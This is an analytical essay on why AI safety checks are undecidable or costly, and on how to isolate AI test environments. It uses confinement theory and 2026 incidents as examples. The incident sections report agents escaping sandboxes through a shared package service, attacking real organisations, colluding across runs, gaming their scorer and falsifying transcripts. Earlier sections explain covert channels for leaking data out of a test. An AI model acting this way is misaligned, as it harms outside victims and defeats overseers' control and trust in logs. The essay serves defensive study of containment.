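Even if a system is certain to stop eventually, no general test can determine whether it will do harm if there is no limit on its inputs, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if one could. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and does harm if T has halted by then. The program stops for every n, but determining whether any n leads to harm means determining whether T ever halts on I, which is the halting problem.

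Another proposal is a reward that falls the longer the system runs, so that stopping eventually becomes its best option. This works only if the system actually maximizes its reward, which someone would have to verify. By contrast, a counter outside the system doesn't depend on the system's goals.

Because each computation ends, a second program can also inspect every output and replace any it rejects with one it has approved in advance. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing this second program, which has to recognise bad outputs. They also stress that making safety decidable doesn't make a system safe. For example, an agent with a perfectly reliable counter can still send a misleading email on its first step.

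In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a finite check covers only one finite system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide which statements are true of all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that nobody can certify an AI system for every possible finite hardware configuration. But the company doesn't need such a certificate, because it knows which machines the agent will run on and can limit how much memory the agent uses.

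### Tests that err only on the side of caution

The theorem rules out a harm test that is always right, but it allows one that never passes a harmful program and sometimes rejects a safe one. The simplest such test rejects every program, but engineers can build tests that also accept some safe programs.

Most of the methods in the five-state proof work this way. They look for a larger and simpler set that contains all of a machine's configurations (its state, its position and the contents of its tape at each step), instead of following those configurations exactly. If the set contains no halting configuration and no step leads out of it, the machine can never halt. If a method doesn't find such a set, it doesn't determine whether the machine halts.

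The company could reason about its agent in the same way, using the set of situations in which the agent has no connection to the customer database. If the agent starts in one of these situations and none of its tools can open a connection, it can never delete the database, whatever its language model produces. This test rejects every agent that has a connection, including those that would never misuse it.

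Any cautious test that always gives an answer must wrongly reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could add a list of those exceptions and obtain a test that is always right, which is impossible. Engineers can keep improving a cautious test so that it passes more safe programs, but every improved version will still wrongly reject infinitely many. The company only needs the test to pass a safe agent that is good enough to use.

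A test that only watches runs can't give this kind of assurance unless the runs cover every possibility. Gumbau Mezquita considers any test that checks a finite number of inputs and passes every program that behaves correctly on them. He proves that for every such test there is a program that behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. The proof doesn't show that a real AI system is likely to be such a program, and he calls that an empirical question.

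### Systems that change themselves

All these methods test a program that stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certification also fails when a system can rewrite itself. He describes self-modification as a function Φ that takes the text of a program x and returns the text of its next version, Φ(x). He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, that of keeping the same status after the change.

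From this he concludes that even if the current version is known to be acceptable, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. This doesn't follow from his theorem, and one of his own examples contradicts it. In that example, a program is acceptable if it gives a result for every input, but after the change it can give a result only for the input 0. The new version is therefore never acceptable, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct.

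No general method can predict the safety of every self-modifying system, even when the current version is known to be harmless. Suppose a harmless program contains the text of some T and I, and its next version will be HaltHarm with that T and I. No algorithm can predict for every T and I whether the next version will do harm. There may still be good methods for systems that change only in limited ways.

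Gumbau Mezquita also rejects using a second AI system to supervise the first. He argues that a supervisor able to follow everything a general system might do must be just as general, and so would need a supervisor of its own. This objection is reasonable if the supervisor has to work out by itself whether each change is safe. It is much weaker if the first system has to supply a proof of safety with each change, because a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than one that finds them.

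The coding agent could change itself without redesigning its language model. If its standing instructions are in a file in the repository, it can edit them like any other file. Gumbau Mezquita discusses two remedies that would work here. One is to restrict the changes a system may make, which he thinks sacrifices generality. The other is to stop the system after each change until someone has checked the new version, which he thinks sacrifices speed. This company would sacrifice little with either, since it can make the file read-only or hold each edit until the engineers have tested the agent with the new instructions. If it does neither, the agent may soon be running on instructions that nobody has tested.

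## What a finite simulation can settle, and its cost

The proof that no general harm test exists depends on programs that can run for an unlimited time. Real computers have finite memory and releases have deadlines, so a company can ask a narrower question: does R cause harm on D within t steps? If the engineers have D and can recognise harm in the record, a simple procedure always answers it:

```
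HarmWithin(R, D, t):
    run R on D for at most t steps
    if any of those steps is harmful, return TRUE
    otherwise, return FALSE
```

The procedure always finishes, because it stops R after t steps if R hasn't already stopped. It works even on HaltHarm, the program that runs some T on I and harms people if T halts, because the engineers only need to see whether the harmful act happens within t steps, not what T would do later. MIT's *Lecture 15* uses the same method, running a Turing machine for a given number of steps to decide whether it accepts an input within that limit.

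Legg and Veness (2011) needed such a limit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they built an intelligence test for software agents out of randomly generated programs. Some of those programs never halt, and no procedure can identify all of them. Legg and Veness remark that in practice there is little difference between a program that never halts and one that takes too long, so they discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a single round of the test. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit.

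They could easily generate more programs to replace the ones they discarded. A company with one agent to release can't do that, but it can make the agent stop after t steps in real use, as it does in the test, so that there is no later behaviour for the test to miss. The limit then has to apply to everything the agent starts, because a script it schedules for midnight can still delete the customer database even if the agent stops at noon.

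### No general shortcut

Running R for t steps is slow when t is large, so a faster test would be valuable. Suppose someone claims to have one, called Quick(P, X, t). It always answers correctly whether program P does harm on input X within t steps, and for large t it never takes more than half of t steps itself. Then anyone could choose a large t and write this program:

```
Spoil(P):
    if Quick(P, P, t) is TRUE, stop
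    otherwise, HarmHumans()
```

When Spoil runs on its own text, Quick returns a prediction within t/2 steps, which leaves time for the harmful act. If Quick predicts harm, Spoil stops without doing any. If Quick predicts no harm, Spoil does harm before step t. Quick is wrong in both cases, so no such test exists.

This is Turing's halting argument with a time limit added, and it is also the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can answer more questions if they have more time. For any reasonable time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, there is a yes-or-no question that some program can answer in about f(n) × log f(n) steps, but that no program can answer in a time that grows more slowly than f(n).

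The extra factor of log f(n) comes from imitating one machine with another. Kabanets (2003), in *CMPT 710*, uses a simple imitation that takes on the order of T³ steps to imitate T steps. Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, give one that takes only about T log T. For a billion steps, ignoring constant factors, this is 3 × 10^10 steps instead of 10^27. Engineers who run the program itself, as the company does with its coding agent, avoid these extra steps.

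The difficulty of the question also depends on the notation for t. In binary, a trillion takes 40 digits, and each further digit doubles the number of steps that t can represent. The time needed to run the program can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the question. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. The question of whether a program halts within t steps, with t in binary, is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it belongs to this class and that an algorithm can quickly translate every other question in the class into it.

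*A complete language for EXPTIME* (University of Pittsburgh, 2008) gives a short proof that no method can always predict in polynomial time whether a machine halts within t steps. Polynomial time means that the method's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. If a machine answers a question in at most 2^(n^k) steps, then the answer is yes exactly when the machine accepts within 2^(n^k) steps. That limit has only about n^k binary digits, so the translated question is short. A polynomial-time method for predicting halting would therefore answer every EXPTIME question in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

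This matters less for short runs. If an agent may take at most a million steps, the company can run all of them. Whether running the program counts as polynomial time also depends on how engineers write t. If they wrote it as a row of t marks, the question would be as long as the run, and the same work would count as polynomial time.

Both results concern methods that have to work for every program, so neither shows that a particular program has no shortcut. Spoil defeats Quick only because somebody wrote it for that purpose. Suppose a program counts down from 10^30 and then deletes a database. At a billion steps per second, a simulation would take about 30 trillion years to reach the deletion, but anyone who reads the code can predict it. Engineers have no comparable shortcut for predicting everything a large language model will write, though the theorems don't rule one out.

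### Checking every state

Because a computer's memory is finite, it seems possible to find out what it will do even over unlimited time. A computer that stores M bits in total has at most 2^M different states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2^M steps and repeat itself from then on, so engineers who run it for 2^M steps will have seen everything it will ever do.

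A system with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 6 × 10^73 years. The company's agent uses many billions of bits.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that such questions are decidable in theory on finite computers, but they want the check to be feasible. They give 2^80 as an example of a feasible number of steps and contrast it with the 2^1,000,000 states of a one-megabit memory. Even 2^80 steps would take 38 million years at a billion per second, or two weeks at 10^18 per second. A memory with 2^80 states holds only 80 bits, enough for ten letters.

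They also argue that checking any computer takes a much bigger one, which would then need an even bigger one to check it. The checker does need much more time, but not much more memory. For a computer with M bits of memory, it needs only a copy of the computer's state and a counter of about M bits to count 2^M steps.

The number of possible inputs is a separate problem, because a neural network that takes L bits of input can receive 2^L different inputs. If the input is 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possibilities. Many networks divide their inputs into regions, and in each region the output follows a linear formula. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each region instead of each input, but a large network can have far too many regions to check as well.

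They also suggest limiting a system to about 32 final states so that specialists can examine every one, but this leaves out everything the system does before it reaches a final state.

### Thirty replies

Suppose a colleague replies to the coding agent 30 times in a conversation, each time with one of ten possible messages. There are 10^30 possible histories, and each test run follows only one. If engineers had run a million such conversations every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than one history in a million.

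A deterministic agent sends the same messages as it did in a clean run until it receives a different reply, so the run shows what the agent will do up to that point. If the colleague's first reply is different, the run shows only what the agent's first message will be.

The number of histories falls sharply if the agent treats many replies alike. If it treats each of the ten replies as either permission or refusal, there are 2^30 histories, about a billion, and a computer could work through them. But the engineers would need good reason to believe that the agent treats "yes" and "fine, if you're sure" the same way, and trying each phrase a few times doesn't prove that it does.

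A sample of runs can be enough to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, but an attacker who writes the replies will look for a rare history that leads to harm, and the sample may not include it.

### The second week

A test that runs for a week can't show what the agent does in its second week. Log files that the agent never deletes may fill a disk on the tenth day. If the agent introduces a mistake into the monthly invoicing program, the mistake may go unnoticed until the end of the month. Testing a thousand copies at once gives the engineers more data about the first week, but it still can't show problems that take longer to appear.

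Gumbau Mezquita proved that a program can pass any finite set of tests and fail all others. He extends this to a sequence of systems for which longer testing never helps. At stage t, the testers run tests 0 to t, and the system passes them all but would fail test t + 1. The testers add that test at the next stage, but the new version passes it and would fail test t + 2.

Faster computers would let the engineers fit only a little more into the week if the agent spends most of its time waiting. Suppose in a normal week the agent computes for one day in total and waits for the other six, while colleagues review its changes and other systems finish their nightly jobs. If it computes ten times as fast, the same work takes 6.1 days instead of seven. Even with an infinitely fast computer, it would take six. To shorten the waiting, the engineers would have to set the clock forward and invent colleagues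 who answer at once, which brings back the problem of made-up replies.

Slow testing also creates what Gumbau Mezquita calls an "uncertified window", a period after release when a new version is already acting but its test is still running. If the company installs a new version of its agent every Monday and each test takes two weeks, its staff will always be working with a version that nobody has finished testing.

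### PSPACE-hardness

Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifying even a fixed, finite AI system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument uses descriptive complexity, which relates the difficulty of checking a property to the logical language needed to state it. On finite structures whose elements have an order, least fixed-point logic can express exactly the properties that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Repeated steps in this logic can only add to earlier results. Partial fixed-point logic also allows steps that remove earlier results, and on the same structures it can express exactly the properties that an algorithm can check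 with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE). Gumbau Mezquita holds that safety requirements for a self-improving system need partial fixed-point logic or something stronger.

He asserts this without proving it, and some important requirements need less. Whether a system can ever reach a state in which the customer database is gone is a question that least fixed-point logic can express. (The check is then polynomial in the number of states, which is already enormous.)

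A variant of HaltHarm leads to his conclusion without that assumption. Let T be a program that answers a PSPACE question using limited memory, and let the harmful act follow only if the answer is yes. Any harm test that works for all programs with limited memory can then answer every PSPACE question, so the test is PSPACE-hard.

He uses chess as an example, giving about 10^44 positions for the ordinary board and calling chess on N×N boards PSPACE-complete. Chess on N×N boards is actually EXPTIME-complete, because a game on a large board can last for exponentially many moves. Games that must end after polynomially many moves are often PSPACE-complete, and Arora and Barak describe finding the best strategy in a game as the essence of PSPACE. The correction strengthens his example, because EXPTIME-complete problems provably take more than polynomial time, by the time hierarchy theorem. Most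 computer scientists believe that some PSPACE problems do too, but nobody has proved it.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, where P is the class of questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, then some requirements have no "sub-exponential" verification procedure. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. A procedure that takes n^(log₂ n) steps on an input of size n is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. For n = 1,000, it takes about 10^30 steps, while 2^n is about 10^301. He also writes of an explosion of memory, but questions in PSPACE by definition need only polynomial memory, though the time needed to answer them may grow exponentially.

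He derives a trilemma from the hardness result. If P ≠ PSPACE, no verifier can reject every unsafe system, pass every safe one and always answer in polynomial time. A company can still build a test that does any two of these, and a cautious test fails some safe systems.

### Computational irreducibility

None of these results identifies a particular process that people can predict only by running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many such processes exist, and he calls them computationally irreducible. The fastest way to find the state of an irreducible process after a million steps is to work through every step. Wolfram suggested that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

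Many of his examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and at each step its new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. One of them, Rule 110, is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation if it starts with the right row.

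Wolfram's claim about most of the complex rules is a hypothesis based on computer experiments. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), treat rule 110 as the only one of the 256 rules proven to be irreducible, and they infer its irreducibility from its universality. Universality is a reason to expect that no shortcut works for every starting row, but some rows are easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which rule 110 leaves unchanged.

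Israeli and Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram that people seldom need to know every detail. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with one symbol, and looked for a simpler rule that the symbols follow. Let a(0) be the starting row, f_A the original rule, f_B the simpler rule and C the replacement of blocks by symbols. The simpler rule has to satisfy this condition for every starting row and every t:

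```
C(f_A^(N·t) · a(0)) = f_B^t · C(a(0))
```

Running the original rule and then discarding the detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the simpler rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells into blocks of three and label a block 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. A stretch of 30 ones that fills ten blocks loses a block at each end every three steps, so we can predict that it will disappear after 15 steps without running rule 146.

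Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. Rule 110 is among the 240, but one of its simplifications predicts almost nothing, and they admit that it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. The simplification replaces each block of five cells with 1 if the block is 01010 and with 0 otherwise, so the simplified row is all zeros after one step and stays that way.

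Later accounts make the result for rule 110 sound more impressive. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes rule 110 as having turned out to be "a much simpler predictable system" at this level, and *Prediction* (2010) describes the result similarly. The simplification of rule 146 is more informative, but nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

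### Whether harm is a coarse feature

Physics has a better example of coarse prediction. According to *Prediction*, an office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature is still easy to predict because it depends on an average over all the molecules. Some harms also depend on totals or averages. For example, whether the coding agent will overload the company's servers depends on the total number of requests it sends, which engineers can estimate without predicting any single request.

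Other harms depend on one small detail. On many computers, the command `rm -rf ~/build` deletes a folder called "build". With one extra space, `rm -rf ~ /build` deletes all the user's personal files. An engineer who predicts that the agent will "clean up the build folder" has predicted its behaviour quite well, but still doesn't know whether it will do harm.

A verdict of harmful or harmless is coarse in that it reduces a whole run to a single bit. But Israeli and Goldenfeld also require that two situations with the same coarse description have the same coarse future. A description that leaves out single characters fails this condition because it can't distinguish the two commands. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try different blocks until they found some that worked, but the company has less choice because it has to predict the harms that people care about.

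The company can change the system so that single details matter less. For example, if the system keeps deleted files for 30 days and an extra space in a command deletes the wrong ones, somebody can recover them with an hour of work. The files are lost only if nobody notices they are missing within the 30 days.

The company can also prevent the unpredictable part of the system from causing some harms. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits never depend on the letters, so anyone who needs only the digits can ignore the letters. The rule that passes only agents with no connection to the customer database works the same way, because whether an agent has that connection doesn't depend on what its language model writes. This separation isn't possible for a misleading email, because the harm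 is in the wording.

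## What an isolated test environment must guarantee

A mail server that delivers no mail keeps the coding agent's misleading emails from reaching real colleagues during a test. A run also has less obvious effects, such as the heat from the processor and the time the test finishes. An exact definition of isolation has to cover these too.

### The requirement in symbols

Let V be the verdict, and let O be everything else that anyone outside the test environment can observe, during the run or after it. The environment is isolated if the following holds for any two programs R₁ and R₂, any observation o, and any verdict v that both programs can receive:

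```
P(O = o | R₁ ran, V = v) = P(O = o | R₂ ran, V = v)
```

This condition means that someone who knows the verdict can't learn anything more about what ran inside by observing the world outside. If R₁ is the coding agent, R₂ is a program that does nothing, and both pass, then the network traffic, the electricity meter and the other machines in the building must behave alike in both cases. The condition compares probabilities because all of these vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the test.

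The condition also rules out harmless effects, such as slightly warming the server room. This strictness is useful because engineers can apply the condition without recognising harm. They only have to check whether anything outside depends on what ran inside.

Information may enter the environment but not leave it, so engineers can put a frozen copy of a package registry inside. Live downloads break this rule even if the agent can't upload anything, because every download starts with a request that someone outside can see.

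The condition is a version of noninterference, a property that *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for computers that handle both secret and public information. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part sees afterwards. On a military computer, for example, a user without clearance must see the same thing whether or not a colleague is working on secret files. In an AI test, the AI system takes the place of the colleague, and the rest of the world takes the place of the user.

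The original definition concerned deterministic machines and required identical outputs. Lecture notes from Purdue University point out that this may be too strong, using encryption as an example. Suppose the engineers back up the run's record outside the environment. They first pad it to a fixed length and encrypt it with a random key of the same length, which they use only once. Two programs then produce different backups, so a rule that requires identical outputs forbids these backups. But without the key, each backup is a random string whichever program ran, so the condition on probabilities allows them.

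A monitor cannot enforce this condition, just as it cannot enforce a general rule against leaking secrets, so the engineers have to rely on how they build the environment.

### Lampson's confined program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. A customer who gets wrong answers has them as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

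Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. The program could store the data until its owner next used it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the data to the owner in a message. It could hide some data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. It could also open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect its own work slowing down.

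He sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places the program can write to and someone outside can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out. The rest are covert channels, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even ordinary use of the disk involves the operating system. His second rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either trustworthy or also confined. The customer decides in advance what may go into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Where this is too inefficient, the customer can accept a leak of limited size. Lampson warned that a program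 that works when unconfined may not work under confinement, which makes an AI test less realistic.

An AI company is in the position of Lampson's customer, and the AI system is the program it doesn't trust. Lampson didn't need to worry about the program's output to the customer, but the company does, because the system's output may affect whether its engineers release it.

### Networks, hardware and clocks

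Engineers can't test the general condition directly, since they would have to compare all possible programs. They have to break it into guarantees about particular parts of the environment.

The run must have no effect through a network or on physical equipment. The engineers can disconnect the test machines from the internet and the company's own network, and keep printers and other devices away from them. Lampson's second rule also applies to the server that supplies software packages. If the agent and the company's programmers download packages from the same server, anything the agent changes there could end up in real products. The engineers need a separate server inside the environment, and they must assume the agent might take it over.

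Disconnecting the machines doesn't close the covert channels. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, lists system load, locks and power consumption among them, and explains that a program can also convey information through the timing of events. A password of 16 characters chosen at random from the 94 on an ordinary keyboard contains about 105 bits, so even a program that leaks only one bit every ten seconds can send it in less than 18 minutes. Random noise slows such a channel but doesn't close it. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets the information through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the system.

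An agent that controls when its test ends can also use the finishing time to send information out. If someone outside sees that time to the nearest second, the choice of second within a single day can carry 16.4 bits. The company can close this channel by announcing every verdict at the same hour, even when a run ends early.

Programs that share a processor are harder to separate, because each can affect how fast the other runs. One remedy, described in Purdue University's notes on a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner, is to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure whether this could work, since users can also judge time from outside the computer. He concluded that closing covert channels slows a system down unreasonably. The company can avoid much of the problem by running its tests on machines that do nothing else, although their electricity use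 and heat could still leak information. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so the company can never be sure that it has found them all.

### Other runs, past and present

Companies often test many copies of an agent at once, so the environment must isolate each run from the other runs as well as from the outside world. Agents that share what they find may get past a barrier that none of them could pass alone. Contact between runs also weakens the evidence they provide. If 1,000 independent runs contain no harm, the engineers can be 95% confident that harm occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of runs under the same conditions. They learn much less if 999 of the agents are following a message from the first, because those runs are not independent.

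A run must also leave nothing behind for later runs. Lampson assumed that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. After each run of its test, the company must therefore rebuild the machines and delete any files, accounts or stored passwords that the agent created on other services.

If the developer trains the model on the results of test runs, a new behavior can pass from one run to the next through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, even if the developer rebuilds the machines between runs. Training a model in a badly sealed environment may teach it to look for the gaps.

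### Logs, weights and readers

*The AGI Containment Problem* defines containment as stopping an AI system from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation and keeping observations of the system accurate during the test. Accurate observation matters because even a perfectly sealed test is useless if the agent can edit its own log. The company should record the agent's commands on a machine that the agent's tools can't reach. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, also recommend adding security boundaries inside the environment to protect its tripwires.

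The weights need similar protection. If an agent copied its weights to a computer elsewhere, someone could run it there, and the engineers could no longer stop it by switching off the test machines.

The people who read the output are also part of the boundary. Suppose the agent's log contains the message, "The repair is finished, but I can't verify it without access to the package registry. Please enable the connection." An engineer who grants this request opens the environment. Babcock and colleagues want to limit the channels between the system and its operators. The company can also decide before the run what it will do after each possible verdict, and have its engineers record any request in the output without acting on it.

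Engineers who read the log carry what they remember out of the test environment. To satisfy the condition, they may pass on only the verdict, and nothing else they do may depend on what they read. If they discuss the whole log with colleagues, the company has let out far more information than the verdict alone.

### What a verdict can carry

Some information has to leave the test, which is why Chalmers, as Yampolskiy recounts, called a completely leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

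A verdict with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a grade on a 16-point scale carries at most 4 bits. If the company lets out a grade for each of 1,000 runs, the grades can carry 4,000 bits, enough for 500 characters of text. A one-megabyte log from a single run can carry 8 million bits.

These are upper limits. A program reaches them only if it can produce whichever grade it needs and someone outside knows how to decode the grades. If each run either passes or fails, and each independently has a 99% chance of passing, 1,000 verdicts carry about 81 bits on average instead of 1,000.

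Lampson similarly concluded that a strict format can reduce what leaks through the bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero takes much more drastic measures. The company can narrow its own channel by releasing a single yes or no for all 1,000 runs together, but the engineers then learn less about what went wrong and how to repair it.

A one-bit verdict is too small to carry a password, but it is still large enough to get a harmful agent released.

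### Connections to the internet in 2026

In 2026, several of these guarantees failed during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Developers usually run such tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in released products, because they want to measure the model's full ability, so the test environment has to provide most of the protection.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report explains that each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off workspace without direct internet access. Many tests shared an internal service for installing software packages. The service had security flaws that nobody knew about, and from 8 July agents used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data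 service and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this was done by an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release.

The mistake was to break Lampson's second rule, because the confined agents could call a program that was neither trustworthy nor under the same confinement. OpenAI similarly concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that have their own connections.

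OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside partner that provided the environment had left the connection open.

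According to Anthropic, the models mostly assumed that what they encountered was part of the simulation. In four runs, the fictional company they were told to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of its data. It continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

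In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. In the remaining run, an experimental model attacked a real company but stopped once it found evidence that its target was real.

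Features that make a test realistic can become dangerous if its environment isn't sealed. A believable company name is harmless inside a sealed network, but here it led the model to a real company. The order to break in was also harmless as long as every target was imaginary.

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes 122 runs with seven models in simulated networks. AISI had left the internet connected on purpose, to let the models download tools and to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. This made the tests more realistic but less isolated. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

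In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Under the condition on observations, the test was never isolated, because what happened on the public internet depended on which agent was running. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, but this is true only of the barrier around AISI's own systems.

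### Contact between agents

The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with one from Redwood Research. These figures are estimates because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

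The agents communicated through the shared package service, which in Lampson's terms was a storage channel. They didn't need a security flaw. METR understands that nobody had designed the service to keep its users from communicating, and the access agents needed to install packages was enough. A separate copy of the service for each run would have closed this channel.

Most of the agents that started looking for help had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any of its models, but that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. METR found that agents divided up the work of finding ways to fool the program that scored them, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. According to METR, the agents together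 achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

Agents also made contact with each other in AISI's test. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

This makes AISI's numbers hard to interpret. One of the 10 runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5. That is one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%) and nine of Mythos 5's 43 (21%). But AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left behind, so the 21% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would do such things by itself.

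### Leftovers and altered records

OpenAI had rebuilt the package service once before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been using it to exchange notes since May and had taken control of it by early July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, replaced it and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had found a new way to leave messages in the replacement.

OpenAI notes that it trained the model behind these agents while the earlier channel was open. When it later reviewed the training records, it found that agents had sometimes learned to use improvised channels and that training had reinforced the habit. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply. Replacing the server removed the old notes, but months of training while agents could use them had already shaped the model's weights.

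Ordinary leftovers also caused trouble. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require either model to have any information about the other.

The records of the runs weren't fully reliable either. METR reports that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, because agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. The alterations METR saw were all small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. These statements may be compatible, since a log can contain every command an agent gave and still mislead a reader about what the commands did. Even small alterations matter to a company that bases its verdict on transcripts, because an agent needs to hide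 only the command that did harm.

### Warnings and searches

OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't see the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

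The engineers who watch a test have to ignore what the agent asks for but react to what it does. A rule written before the test makes both easier. For example, the company could stop the test after any contact between two agents until someone has explained the contact, so the engineers don't have to judge whether the messages look serious.

Reviewing the records afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, as Lampson's remark about leaks would suggest. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts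 to find four models*, all four incidents happened in environments built by the same outside partner. The first search could have missed other incidents too, though the much larger second search makes this less likely.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the environment and now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, which separate them more strictly from the host computer. Two independent layers of controls restrict the agents' network access, so one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to bypass them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach.

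Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and that a new system scans its models' actions as they work and stops attempts to escape. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and Reuters reports that it had resumed them by 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

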